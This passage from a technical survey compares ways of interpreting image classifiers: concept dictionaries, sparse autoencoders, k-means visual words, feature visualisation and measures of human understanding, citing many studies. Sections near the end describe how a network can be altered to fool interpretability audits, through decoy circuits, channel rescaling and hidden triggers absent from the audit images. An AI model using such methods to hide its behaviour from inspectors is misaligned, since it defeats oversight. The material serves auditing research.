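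In one of those mistakes, a ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. A heatmap shows only which regions mattered, but CRAFT found that the two most influential concepts were dirt and something like ski trousers, which people often wear when they shovel snow.

A late layer can merge several patterns into one concept because they all support the same class. To separate them, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the highest codes for a confusing concept and factorises their activations in an earlier layer. In a test where people picked the odd one out of five crops, this extra factorisation raised accuracy from 61% to 67% for 37 non-experts and from 70% to 75% for 36 machine-learning experts, though the experts' improvement was not statistically significant.

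A more practical test measured whether explanations help people predict a network's decisions on new images. Participants studied images with the network's predictions and explanations, then predicted its decisions without help. The scores below are their accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who studied the predictions without explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped.

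| Task | CRAFT | CRAFT without heatmaps | ACE | Best ordinary heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 1.53 | 1.38 | 1.15 | 1.34 |
| Types of leaf | 1.15 | 1.12 | 1.05 | 1.13 |
| Red fox or kit fox | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

CRAFT helped people find the deliberate bias in the husky and wolf classifier. In the last two of three sessions, they predicted over 95% of the classifier's decisions correctly. On leaves, CRAFT barely beat the best heatmap, and on foxes, people did worse with its explanations than with none. CRAFT beat ACE on every task, but this doesn't establish that mixtures are better than clusters, because Fel and colleagues also changed how they prepared image regions and ranked concepts.

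### How much a concept matters

Like a visual word, a concept may have no effect on the prediction. The 2023 framework treats a concept's importance as how much the class score changes when we change the amount of that concept in the codes.

TCAV, the measure used by ACE and ICE, is based on the slope, which is how fast the class score changes as the code increases. Suppose the score for "car" rises by 4 for each unit of wheel and by 1 for each unit of window. The slopes are then 4 and 1 for every image. Multiplying the slope by the code gives the contribution. In an image with codes of 0.1 for wheel and 0.9 for window, the wheel contributes 0.4 and the window 0.9, so the window matters more in this image.

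CRAFT uses total Sobol indices, which come from a field called sensitivity analysis. It multiplies each code by a random number between 0 and 1, reconstructs the activations, and records the class score *Y*. If *M<sub>i</sub>* is the random number for concept *i*, and *M*<sub>∼*i*</sub> stands for all the others, the index is

$$S_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}_{M_i}(Y\mid M_{\sim i})\bigr]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

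The numerator is the average variance that remains when only concept *i* can change. In the example, the contributions add up, so the indices are proportional to their squares, which gives 0.16 for the wheel and 0.84 for the window. If concepts interact, as when a wheel counts only if a window is also present, the index includes that effect. A variance cannot be negative, so a concept that counts against the class gets the same index as one that counts equally strongly for it.

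To compare importance scores, Fel and colleagues removed concepts in order of importance and measured how quickly the class score fell. They proved that multiplying the slope by the code gives the best possible order when the concepts come from the layer just before a linear classifier. Three other methods, including removing each concept in turn, are also optimal there. This guarantee doesn't extend to earlier layers, where importance estimates were generally less faithful.

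Each image has its own scores, so a researcher can also measure how often a concept is the most important one, and how accurate the network is on those images. For lemons, peel texture was the most important concept in 90% of the images. A pile of round yellow objects was a much less reliable clue, with an accuracy of only 40%. The network's reliance on peel texture also explained why it called an orange a lemon.

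### Are learned directions easier to interpret than neurons?

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) compared neurons with directions from k-means, PCA, NMF, a sparse autoencoder and another standard method. They used an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 and averaged each channel over the whole image. For each neuron or direction, they took the five images that activated it most and used another network to measure how similar the images looked.

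K-means directions scored higher than neurons and all the other methods. Their average was −0.0159, compared with −0.0188 for the best sparse autoencoder, but the units are arbitrary, so we can't tell from these numbers how large the difference would seem to a person. Results were similar with 128, 256 or 512 clusters. The advantage over neurons was largest when similarity meant sharing a colour and smallest when it meant sharing a category.

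The automatic score matched human choices only moderately well (0.71, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) and did worse in later layers. K-means directions also beat neurons in untrained networks, so their advantage is not good evidence that training stores concepts across groups of neurons. Images that match on many channels may simply tend to look more alike, as with the "tight" patches of Wang and colleagues.

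The human data behind the score also had a problem, because people could evidently rule out the wrong answer without understanding the neuron. They had seen images that activated a neuron strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chosen which of two new images would activate it strongly. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) repeated this task but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the range, which reveal little about the neuron. People were still right 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer.

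### Dictionaries that change between runs

Sparse autoencoders have become the usual way to build large concept dictionaries for vision models. They train like other neural networks, so they can handle hundreds of millions of activation vectors, and they reconstruct activations better than NMF at the same sparsity. But repeating the training can produce quite different concepts.

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) measured this by training each method four times on the same data, changing only the random starting point. They matched directions from different runs as closely as possible, then averaged the cosine similarity of the pairs, which is 1 for identical dictionaries. The table gives results for DINOv2 with 2,000 concepts. Unlike ordinary NMF, the two NMF variants can handle negative activations.

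| Method | Variation in activations reproduced | Similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| TopK sparse autoencoder | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| Relaxed archetypal sparse autoencoder | 89.3% | 0.93 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.93 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.93 |

A TopK autoencoder keeps only the *K* largest codes for each vector. Fel and colleagues take its similarity of about 0.5 between runs to mean that roughly half the concepts reappear in a second run and the rest are new. The average could be the same if every concept changed moderately. Either way, a researcher who names a concept from one run may not find it in the next. In one example, the second most important concept for "rabbit" had no close match in another run.

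Their remedy builds the dictionary from k-means centres. They cluster the activation vectors into 32,000 groups, and then require every direction to be a weighted average of the centres, plus a small adjustment in the "relaxed" version:

$$D=WC+\Lambda$$

Here *D* is the dictionary, with directions as rows, *C* contains the centres, *W* contains non-negative weights that sum to one for each direction, and *Λ* is the adjustment. This keeps the directions close to activations that real images produce. The directions are built from k-means words, but the sparse autoencoder can still describe a patch as a mixture of several directions.

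The new dictionaries were also better at separating objects. Fel and colleagues used collages of four objects to test whether a single concept could be used to predict each object's presence. On DINOv2, average accuracy was 0.77 for k-means, 0.81 for the TopK autoencoder and 0.94 for the relaxed archetypal one. K-means was at a disadvantage because it could give each collage only one label, although each contained four objects. The baseline was also high, because with 9 to 20 possible objects, always answering "absent" would be right 56–80% of the time.

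The data may not determine a unique dictionary. If a patch can use both directions in a pair and its codes can be negative, the wheel and window directions in the two-channel example reconstruct every vector exactly, and so do PCA's two directions. Reconstruction error therefore can't distinguish the two pairs.

Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, use a general theorem to work out when such ambiguity disappears. For one type of dictionary learning, they recover a classic condition. If each activation vector is an exact mixture of at most *s* concepts, every set of 2*s* or fewer directions must be linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. If two different codes gave the same vector, their difference would have at most 2*s* non-zero entries and would combine the directions to give zero, which the condition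 rules out. With enough suitably varied data, the dictionary is then unique, apart from the order and scale of its concepts.

The usual sparse autoencoder model doesn't impose this condition on the directions, so it doesn't have the same guarantee. A researcher can check after training whether the directions meet the condition. Even if they do, the theorem concerns ideal data and exact mixtures, and it doesn't guarantee that training will find the unique answer or that people will understand that answer.

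### Concepts broken into pieces

A repeatable dictionary can still divide an object unhelpfully. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) found that sparse autoencoders often split one visual concept between several directions. For example, a direction for "grass" may be active on some patches of a lawn but not on their neighbours, leaving holes in the map.

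They attribute this partly to the training objective, which adds up a separate loss for each patch. Shuffling an image's patches together with their codes leaves the total unchanged, so the objective doesn't favour a concept that covers a whole lawn over one that covers scattered pieces of it. But a patch's activations do depend on its neighbours. In DINOv2, neighbouring patches predicted a patch's activations better than the same number of random patches from the same image did.

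Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, divides each patch's codes into two parts. It estimates the first part from the neighbouring patches alone, and training penalises differences between neighbours. The second part encodes what is left, such as an edge or a small object. On DINOv2, they found the best direction for each type of labelled region and compared its detection score with that of a classifier trained on the labels. With TopK autoencoders, the best directions reached 57.5% of the classifier's score without the spatial method and 65.4% with it.

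The improvement came with worse reconstruction, especially of fine detail. Mencattini and colleagues accept this because they think a dictionary can improve its reconstruction of activations by mixing unrelated patterns in one direction. Losing detail is reasonable for regions such as lawns, but an auditor looking for a small copyright tag would want to check that the reconstruction preserves it. A language model, rather than people, rated how easy the concepts were to interpret.

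K-means has the same limitation, because its objective also sums a separate distance for each position. Wang and colleagues found that different regions of the same vehicle part often had different words. Switching from k-means to a mixture does not fix this, and a spatial penalty might help k-means too.

### Comparing networks through their concepts

Colin and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to rank six vision transformers by how well people understood their concepts. Two were trained on labelled images to classify them. The other four were "foundation models", trained for general use. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained without labels, and CLIP and SigLIP with captions. To compare concepts with similar roles, the researchers chose those that mattered for classifying a shared set of 559 images. They showed people a synthetic image of each concept and nine real images with heatmaps.

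In one task, people clicked where they expected the concept to appear in a new image, with a score of 50 corresponding to chance. In the other task, they described the concept in their own words, and the researchers measured how similar different people's descriptions were. The analysis included about 13,400 answers from 377 people.

| Model | Locating the concept | Agreement between descriptions |
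|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained with class labels | 86.0 | 0.519 |
| ViT-S, a smaller version | 80.3 | 0.493 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the model of the same size trained on labelled images. People were most confident about DINOv2's concepts but located them least accurately. Models whose concepts were active in small, compact regions tended to score higher. Performance on tasks such as classification did not predict the ranking, but with six models, the study could have detected only a very strong relationship.

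The ranking compares the networks using only one kind of sparse autoencoder. If that autoencoder breaks up DINOv2's concepts more than ViT-B's, DINOv2 will seem harder to understand than it is. Repeating the test with a spatial or archetypal autoencoder would help separate the autoencoder's effect from real differences in how easy the networks are to understand.

Dictionaries can also show which concepts two networks share. Channel 7 in one network has nothing to do with channel 7 in another, so their directions can't be compared directly, but both networks can process the same images. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, use this to find concepts that two networks share and concepts that only one represents well. If a wheel concept in each network has high codes for the same images, the concepts probably match. Unstable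 dictionaries could create false differences, so it makes sense to compare two dictionaries from the same network first.

### What one label per patch is good for

K-means words are easy to count. A researcher can say that a wheel word occurs at 12 positions in an image and in 80% of car images, and can use inverse document frequency or a search index without changes. With a mixture, the researcher first has to decide how large the wheel word's weight must be before a patch counts as containing a wheel. Counting also works well for comparing networks, because a simple table can show which words they assign to the same positions.

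The labels are also compact. The autoencoders that Colin and colleagues used allow 38 non-zero codes per patch, so an image with 196 patches can have up to 7,448 codes, each with its own strength, compared with 196 word labels. K-means also has fewer settings to tune than a sparse autoencoder.

A single label per patch can't record combinations of patterns or the strength of each one. A large enough vocabulary can include a separate word for "wheel and window", but 100 basic patterns already make 4,950 possible pairs. The combined word also has no link to the plain wheel word, so someone counting wheels would have to know that both words include them.

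How much information is lost by giving each patch a single word depends on the layer and the images. A researcher can measure the loss by reconstructing each activation vector from its nearest word and then from the best mixture of two words. The comparison is fair only if the single word can also vary in strength, as in the sparse autoencoder with *K* = 1. If the second word removes much of the error for many patches, those patches probably contain combinations that a single label leaves out.

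## What visual words gain and lose against feature visualisation

K-means and the mixture methods learn from activations that real images produce. Feature visualisation can work without any images, using only a trained network and a target. It can therefore show patterns that no photograph in a collection contains, but it can also produce pictures that reveal little about how the network handles photographs.

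### Getting a readable picture

*Feature Visualization* attributes part of the noise in images optimised without constraints to strided convolutions and pooling layers, which create checkerboard patterns in the gradient. Penalising differences between neighbouring pixels reduces the noise but also weakens real edges.

Random transformations are another remedy. Before each step, the program shifts, rotates or rescales the picture slightly, so the search becomes

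$$x^*=\arg\max_x\;\mathbb{E}_T\bigl[a(T(x))\bigr]-\lambda R(x)$$

where *T* is a random transformation and the rest is as before. Most pictures in *Feature Visualization* came from shifts of up to 16 pixels, a change of scale of up to 5%, a rotation of up to 5 degrees and a second shift of up to 8 pixels. A noise pattern that depends on exact pixel positions stops working when the picture moves, whereas a dog's nose still looks like a nose.

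The optimiser can also treat the picture as a sum of waves, from broad to fine, and adjust the strength of each wave instead of individual pixels. Broad waves are much stronger than fine ones in photographs, so the program rescales them to make the optimiser change broad patterns faster. It does something similar for colour, because red, green and blue values tend to rise and fall together. The best possible picture stays the same, but the search takes a different route and usually ends with less noise. A later method, MACO, fixes the strength of every wave at a value typical of photographs and adjusts only how they line up. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO to visualise what the neurons behind a prediction respond to.

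A stronger constraint is to search only among images that a generative model can produce. This gives the most realistic pictures, but a viewer can't easily tell which details come from the network under study and which from the generator. *Feature Visualization* puts all these constraints on a scale from unconstrained noise to a search through real photographs, and visual words are at the photographic end.

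One picture may show only one of the things that activate a unit. To find others, the optimiser can make several pictures at once and reward them for being different. For picture *p*, let *f<sub>ui</sub>* be the activation of channel *i* at position *u*. The program calculates

$$G^{(p)}_{ij}=\sum_u f_{ui}f_{uj},\qquad C=-\sum_p\sum_{q\neq p}\frac{G^{(p)}\cdot G^{(q)}}{\lVert G^{(p)}\rVert\,\lVert G^{(q)}\rVert}$$

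and maximises *C* together with the activation. *G* records which channels are active together but not where, so moving the same pattern to another corner earns no reward. With this term, a unit whose single picture showed one kind of ball produced several kinds. The term can also force in unrelated details, such as eyes.

Clustering is another way to get variety. *Feature Visualization* describes earlier work by Wei and colleagues, who clustered activations from the training images and optimised a picture for each cluster centre, which is in effect a visual word.

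### A snout that usually comes with fur

*Feature Visualization* argues for optimisation mainly on the grounds that it separates what causes an activation from what merely accompanies the cause in photographs. For example, a unit might respond to a dog's snout and ignore fur. Almost every photograph that activates it strongly will also show fur, so someone looking at the photographs might call it a "fur" unit or a "dog" unit. Adding fur doesn't raise the activation, so optimisation would ideally produce a picture of a bare snout.

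K-means would produce a word for furry snouts, because the activation vector includes the channels that respond to fur, and these are active in nearly all patches that contain snouts. The word correctly describes a combination that occurs in the layer, but it doesn't show which part drives the unit or the class score.

The advantage of optimisation shrinks if the unit responds slightly to fur. Suppose its activation is

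$$a=\text{snout}+0.2\times\text{fur}$$

with each quantity between 0 and 1. The optimiser will now add fur, since even a small gain is worth having. Removing the snout would lower the activation by 1 and removing the fur by only 0.2, but the picture shows both and gives no indication of their weights.

A unit in InceptionV1 shows how an optimised picture can mislead. The picture contained two eyes and some downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. When the optimiser had to produce varied pictures, some had no eyes and one had upward curves, so fur texture seemed a better explanation. Photographs supported this. One that strongly activated the unit showed a spoon, which has no eyes or head but was similar to dog fur in colour and texture.

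A visual word could easily leave out the spoon, because the spoon must match dog fur on many channels to join the same cluster as dog fur, but on only one to appear among the unit's top photographs. Visual words therefore discard some of the odd examples that help to separate a cause from the things that usually appear with it.

Editing the images is a more direct test for either method. A researcher can cover the snout in a word's patches, then the fur, and measure how much the class score changes each time. If snout and fur always appear together in the collection, editing is the only way to separate their effects using those images.

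### Coverage, data and cost

| | Visual words | Feature visualisation |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Patterns that recur in the chosen images, including combinations of channels | Any channel, direction or class that the researcher names |
| Dependence on the dataset | High, since other images give other words | None in the basic method, but some newer versions need reference images |
| Patterns outside the data | Cannot show them | Can show them, including some that never occur in practice |
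| Cause or accompaniment | Mixed together until someone edits the images | Partly separated |
| Cost | One pass through the network per image, then clustering | Often thousands of passes per picture |
| Readability | Real patches, though what they share may be unclear | Varies widely between units and methods |

Coverage matters most to someone who doesn't yet know what to look for. Clustering can find railway tracks in a collection of train images without anyone suggesting them. Feature visualisation needs a target first, and the channels in a layer can be combined in endless ways. Visualising each channel separately would still miss a pattern that exists only across several of them.

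Feature visualisation does better than visual words when the collection lacks the important pattern. If an auditor's photographs of horses contain no copyright tags, a vocabulary built from them cannot include a word for the tag. An optimised picture for "horse" might still show one, because the network's weights preserve what it learned from the training images, but the optimiser may find a mane or a saddle first. Visual words are also weak on rare patterns that the collection does contain, because k-means and recurrence rules both favour common ones.

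Optimising a picture for every channel in a layer takes a lot of computation. At 2,560 steps per picture, a 512-channel layer needs about 1.3 million forward passes through the network, enough to process every training image in ImageNet, and each step also needs a backward pass to calculate the changes to the pixels. But for a single suspicious channel, optimising one picture takes much less computation than building a vocabulary.

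### Which pictures help people predict a unit?

Optimised pictures can look convincing without helping anyone understand the network. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) measured how much these pictures help. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1 and nine that activated it weakly. These were either photographs or optimised pictures made with the method from *Feature Visualization*. Participants then chose which of two new photographs would strongly activate the channel.

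In the first experiment, ten people were right 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with optimised pictures. Without any examples, they did little better than guessing. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment, 23 people were right 91% of the time with photographs and 72% with optimised pictures. When they saw just one strongly activating example, accuracy fell to 73% for photographs and about 65% for optimised pictures. Experts did no better than other people, and choosing channels known for their clear pictures made no significant difference.

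Photographs had an obvious advantage because the test questions also used photographs. Borowski and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that people mainly want to know how a network responds to natural images. That is reasonable for most audits, but it means the test couldn't measure what optimised pictures reveal about a unit's response to other kinds of image.

The snout-and-fur argument needs a different test. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) ran one with 323 online participants. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, covering a 90-pixel square in each. One square was placed where it lowered the activation most, and the other where it lowered the activation least. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. If optimised pictures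 isolate causes, they should be especially useful for this task.

| Examples shown | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Optimised pictures | 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture of both, or partly blurred photographs | 66–67% |

The optimised pictures helped a little, but no more than the alternatives. A participant who saw no examples and always chose the copy in which the main object was less covered would have been right 63% of the time. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores.

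For the imagined dog unit, a square big enough to cover the snout would often cover the fur around it too, so this experiment might miss a real advantage in separating them. But optimised pictures gave people no measurable advantage in finding the most important region.

### Nine networks and harder questions

Both experiments used InceptionV1, the network for which the optimisation method was originally tuned. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the task of choosing between two photographs for 767 units in nine networks. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers, of which about 76,000 passed the quality checks. The study did not use optimised pictures for the two transformers because there was no generally accepted way to make them.

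Photographs were more helpful than optimised pictures in every network tested with both, including a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, which gave much better optimised pictures than an ordinary ResNet-50. Accuracy with photographs was around 80% for all nine networks. Larger networks and training sets brought no clear improvement, and two newer designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, did worse than InceptionV1.

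These scores came from the easiest questions, in which one photograph was among the most activating in ImageNet and the other among the least. Zimmermann and colleagues then made the questions harder for two networks by choosing less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of activation, while keeping the examples the same. Accuracy dropped sharply when the examples were photographs and almost to chance when they were optimised pictures. People had evidently learned what an extreme response looked like but not much about the unit's ordinary behaviour.

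### What these tests imply for visual words

These experiments used whole photographs as examples for single channels, and none of them tested a visual vocabulary. The patches for a visual word usually look more alike than the photographs for a channel, so people might find a word easier to recognise. The matching test by Zhang and colleagues supports this only indirectly, because it did not compare words with channels or optimised pictures.

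The causal test is less encouraging. It used photographs blurred everywhere except the patch that most affected the channel, the closest thing in these studies to a visual word shown with its surroundings. These helped no more than ordinary photographs. Someone looking at patches of furry snouts would probably also struggle to say which part mattered.

The harder questions suggest a similar problem for visual words, since seeing the patches nearest a cluster's centre may not help people recognise those near its edge. An experiment could test this by showing people a word's most central patches and asking which of two others belongs to the cluster, when one is just inside the edge and the other just outside.

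### Scoring units without people

Testing whole networks with human participants is too expensive. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model that predicts how similar two images look to people.

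Let *E*<sup>+</sup> and *E*<sup>−</sup> be the sets of strongly and weakly activating examples, and let *s*(*q*, *E*) be the average similarity between a new photograph *q* and the images in a set. For a strongly activating photograph *q*<sup>+</sup> and a weakly activating one *q*<sup>−</sup>, the probability of a correct choice is

$$p=\sigma\Bigl(\alpha\bigl[s(q^+,E^+)-s(q^+,E^-)-s(q^-,E^+)+s(q^-,E^-)\bigr]\Bigr)$$

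where *σ* converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant *α* controls how confident the choices are, and the researchers fitted it to a small share of the human data. The unit's Machine Interpretability Score is the average of *p* over 20 such choices.

The score correlated at 0.80 with the human results for individual units, close to the maximum of 0.82 that noise in the human data would allow. It also predicted how easy people would find untested units. The researchers picked units with very high and very low scores, then recruited 236 people, who found the high-scoring units easier and the low-scoring ones harder than randomly chosen units.

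They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Networks that classified images more accurately tended to have units that were harder to interpret. This is hard to reconcile with Cammarata's report that later improvements made InceptionV1's last layer much easier to interpret, although that report covers only one architecture and relies on a person's judgement of its neurons.

The formula needs only sets of images, so a researcher could apply it to visual words by using patches near a cluster centre as *E*<sup>+</sup> and patches far from it as *E*<sup>−</sup>. Words might score well even in an untrained network, as k-means directions did on the similar measure used by Klindt and colleagues, so a fair test would also need to score clusters from an untrained network of the same design.

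### Can an optimised picture be trusted?

Someone who wants to hide what a network does can modify it so that feature visualisation produces misleading pictures. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Don't trust your eyes* by adding a small circuit to InceptionV1. Part of the circuit detects whether the input is a photograph or a picture from an optimiser, which it did correctly 99.49% of the time. The circuit passes on the original unit's response to photographs but a decoy's response to optimised pictures, so feature visualisation shows what the decoy responds to. The researchers could make a unit's picture show the *Mona Lisa*. With a circuit covering the whole last layer, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

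A second attack, on a ResNet-50, needed no detector. It added filters that stay inactive unless the activation is higher than any photograph produces. Optimisation often reaches such levels, so the added filters dominated the resulting pictures. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly identical pictures, while the network's accuracy did not change.

Nobody normally builds such circuits, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unmodified InceptionV1. They took the optimised picture for a class such as "crocodile" and compared the activations it produced in each layer with those from photographs of crocodiles. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class scored 1 on average and photographs of different classes scored 0. Through the first two thirds of the network, the optimised pictures scored close to 0, meaning that a crocodile picture was about as similar to photographs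 of pizza or flowers as to those of crocodiles. The similarity rose only in the last third.

The network therefore seems to classify an optimised picture as "crocodile" by a different path from the one it uses for photographs. Some of the difference may come from style, since a pencil drawing of a crocodile would probably also differ from photographs in the early layers. But anyone who uses optimised pictures to explain how the network recognises a photographed crocodile is assuming that the two paths are similar, and they differed through most of this network.

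Geirhos and colleagues also found 156 channels in an ordinary ResNet-50 that no ImageNet training image activated. The optimised pictures for these channels looked as plausible as those for other channels. A plausible picture is therefore not evidence that the network uses a channel when it classifies photographs.

The third part of the paper establishes mathematical limits on what feature visualisation can predict. Suppose a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 1, and feature visualisation gives us the images that produce these two extremes. The unit's response to a photograph of a cat could still be 0.1 or 0.9, because many different functions have the same highest and lowest points. Guessing 0.5 can never be wrong by more than 0.5, and Geirhos and colleagues prove that no other rule can guarantee a smaller error for every neural network. Nor can any rule guarantee a correct answer about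 whether the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. These guarantees are possible only under very strong assumptions, for example that the function is constant, or a straight line with a single input.

The proof is about the worst case, and real units are evidently more predictable than that, at least for extreme photographs. Borowski and colleagues' participants answered a similar question correctly 82% of the time using optimised pictures. Geirhos and colleagues don't consider feature visualisation a dead end. They suggest designing networks whose units are simpler functions, and they found a modest link between how straight the optimiser's early path was and how well people understood the unit.

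### Do visual words have the same problems?

The two attacks would have almost no effect on visual words built from photographs, because both were designed to leave the network's response to photographs unchanged. Visual words have a different weakness. In many networks, an attacker can multiply one channel's activations by 10 and divide the next layer's weights for that channel by 10. The outputs stay exactly the same, but the distances between activation vectors change.

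In the earlier example with a 2×2 grid, the vector (3, 4) was closer to word 2, at (0, 1), than to word 1, at (1, 0). If the attacker multiplies the first channel by 10, the vector becomes (30, 4), or about (0.99, 0.13) after scaling to length one. Its squared distance is now 0.02 from word 1 and 1.74 from word 2, so its label changes even though the classifier behaves as before. An auditor could reduce this risk by rescaling every channel to the same spread before clustering, but that choice also affects the words.

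The finding that optimised images take different paths through the network from real ones also mostly doesn't apply to visual words, since these are usually built from real images, which take the paths the auditor wants to explain. It becomes relevant when someone visualises a word by optimisation, as in an activation atlas, or builds words from altered images, such as ACE's grey-padded segments. Silent channels are harmless because a channel that is always zero cannot affect the distance between activations.

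The mathematical result deals only with maxima and minima, but a vocabulary has a similar limitation. Two networks can produce identical activations for every image in a collection and differ on all others. So a network with a hidden trigger could look normal in every word if no image in the collection contained the trigger. If the collection is a random sample of the images the network will encounter, the auditor still has an advantage over someone with only an optimised picture, because testing predictions on a second sample will show how often they are right for such images.

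Geirhos and colleagues also point out that what a neuron does in a network depends on where its output goes, which no picture of what activates it can show. This applies fully to visual words, because a set of patches cannot show where a neuron's output goes either.

### VITAL: matching real activations

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) optimises a picture so that its activations are distributed like those of a reference set of real images, usually 50, rather than to make an activation as high as possible. For a class, the reference set is random images of that class. For a unit inside the network, it is the patches that activate the unit most, with no more than one from each image.

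For each channel, the method sorts the picture's activations from lowest to highest and does the same for each reference image. It then averages the reference values at each rank and reduces the difference

$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n}\bigl(z_{(r)}-\bar z_{(r)}\bigr)^2$$

where *n* is the number of positions, *z*<sub>(*r*)</sub> is the picture's activation at rank *r*, and *z̄*<sub>(*r*)</sub> is the reference average. Suppose a snout channel has values of 0, 0, 2 and 9 in the references. A picture full of snouts might have 9 at all four positions, which an ordinary optimiser would welcome. Here it gives a loss of 52.75, so the method discourages the repeated patterns that clutter many optimised pictures.

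To draw an inner unit, the method also uses layer-wise relevance propagation to calculate each activation's relevance to that unit, then multiplies the activation by that relevance. If the references show snouts against grass, the grass activates some channels but should have little relevance to a snout unit, so it mostly disappears from the picture.

Görgün and colleagues tested whether the ResNet-50 that produced the pictures, and a separate CLIP model, could recognise the intended class.

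| Pictures | Recognised by the ResNet-50 | Recognised by CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| DeepInversion, another method that uses activation statistics | 100% | 29.9% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| Method from *Feature Visualization* | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% |

VITAL's pictures were almost as recognisable to CLIP as photographs. This shows that they look like the class, but the reference images were themselves drawn from that class. When the researchers added 20 images from outside the class to the reference set, CLIP's accuracy fell to 47.3%, while the ResNet-50 still recognised 99.9% of the pictures. The network's own classification is therefore a poor measure of a picture's quality.

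In a test with 42 people that followed the earlier experiment with covered squares, participants gave 95% correct answers for nine inner units with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the method from *Feature Visualization*. That last method had given only 67% in 2021, so the new questions were evidently much easier. Görgün and colleagues report no result for photographs alone, so their study supports VITAL over older optimised pictures but not over real patches.

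Sorting the activations discards their positions, much as a bag of visual words does. This probably contributes to VITAL's trouble with objects whose parts need a particular arrangement, such as ambulances. VITAL also takes two to three minutes per picture for inner units, so drawing all 2,048 channels of ResNet-50's last convolutional layer one after another would take roughly three to four days.

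VITAL is most like visual words when a unit has several meanings. Görgün and colleagues ran k-means on 1,000 patches, then optimised a separate picture for each group to show what its patches had in common. For one ResNet-50 channel, the pictures showed a burrito and a dog's body, and for another, a mattress and a racing car. A single optimised picture would have blended these or shown only one.

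### Splitting units and sampling images in 2026

*DUNE* (2026) clusters a channel's strongest activations by their causes in the layer below. If burritos and dogs activate the channel through different sets of earlier channels, their activations fall into different groups. It then replaces the channel with several subunits, each connected mainly to one group's inputs. The subunits' activations add up exactly to the original channel's, so the network's predictions don't change. Ordinary visual words group patches by their activation vectors in a layer. Two patches could have nearly the same vector but different causes, and clustering by causes would separate them.

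Applying such methods to every unit would be slow. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) proposes an index that ranks units by how likely they are to have several meanings, so researchers can start with the highest-ranked units.

In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) criticise both optimised pictures and top-ranked photographs. Optimised pictures can be unlike anything natural, even with VITAL. With a strict cut-off for photographs, many of the selected images will lie just above it because strong activations are rare, so moving the cut-off slightly can replace many of them.

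They propose sampling images from

$$q(x)=\frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z}$$

where *p*(*x*) is the probability of a natural image, *s*(*x*) is the activation, *β* sets how strongly to favour high activations, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. With *β* at zero, this gives ordinary images. Raising *β* gradually makes strongly activating images more common, with no cut-off. Zhou and colleagues prove that, for a given average activation, this distribution stays as close as possible to natural images by a standard measure. In a test on artificial two-dimensional data with an average activation of 7, its distance from the original distribution was 0.51, compared with 0.62 for a cut-off, on a scale from 0 to 1.

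To use the formula on images, they guide a diffusion model (a type of image generator) with features that a variant of the sparse autoencoder learned from DINOv3. Görgün and colleagues had warned that diffusion models might add details of their own, and a better formula for *q* does not remove that risk.

The same idea could improve how researchers display visual words, and this would not require a generator. They could pick real patches at random, with a probability that falls smoothly with distance from the cluster's centre.
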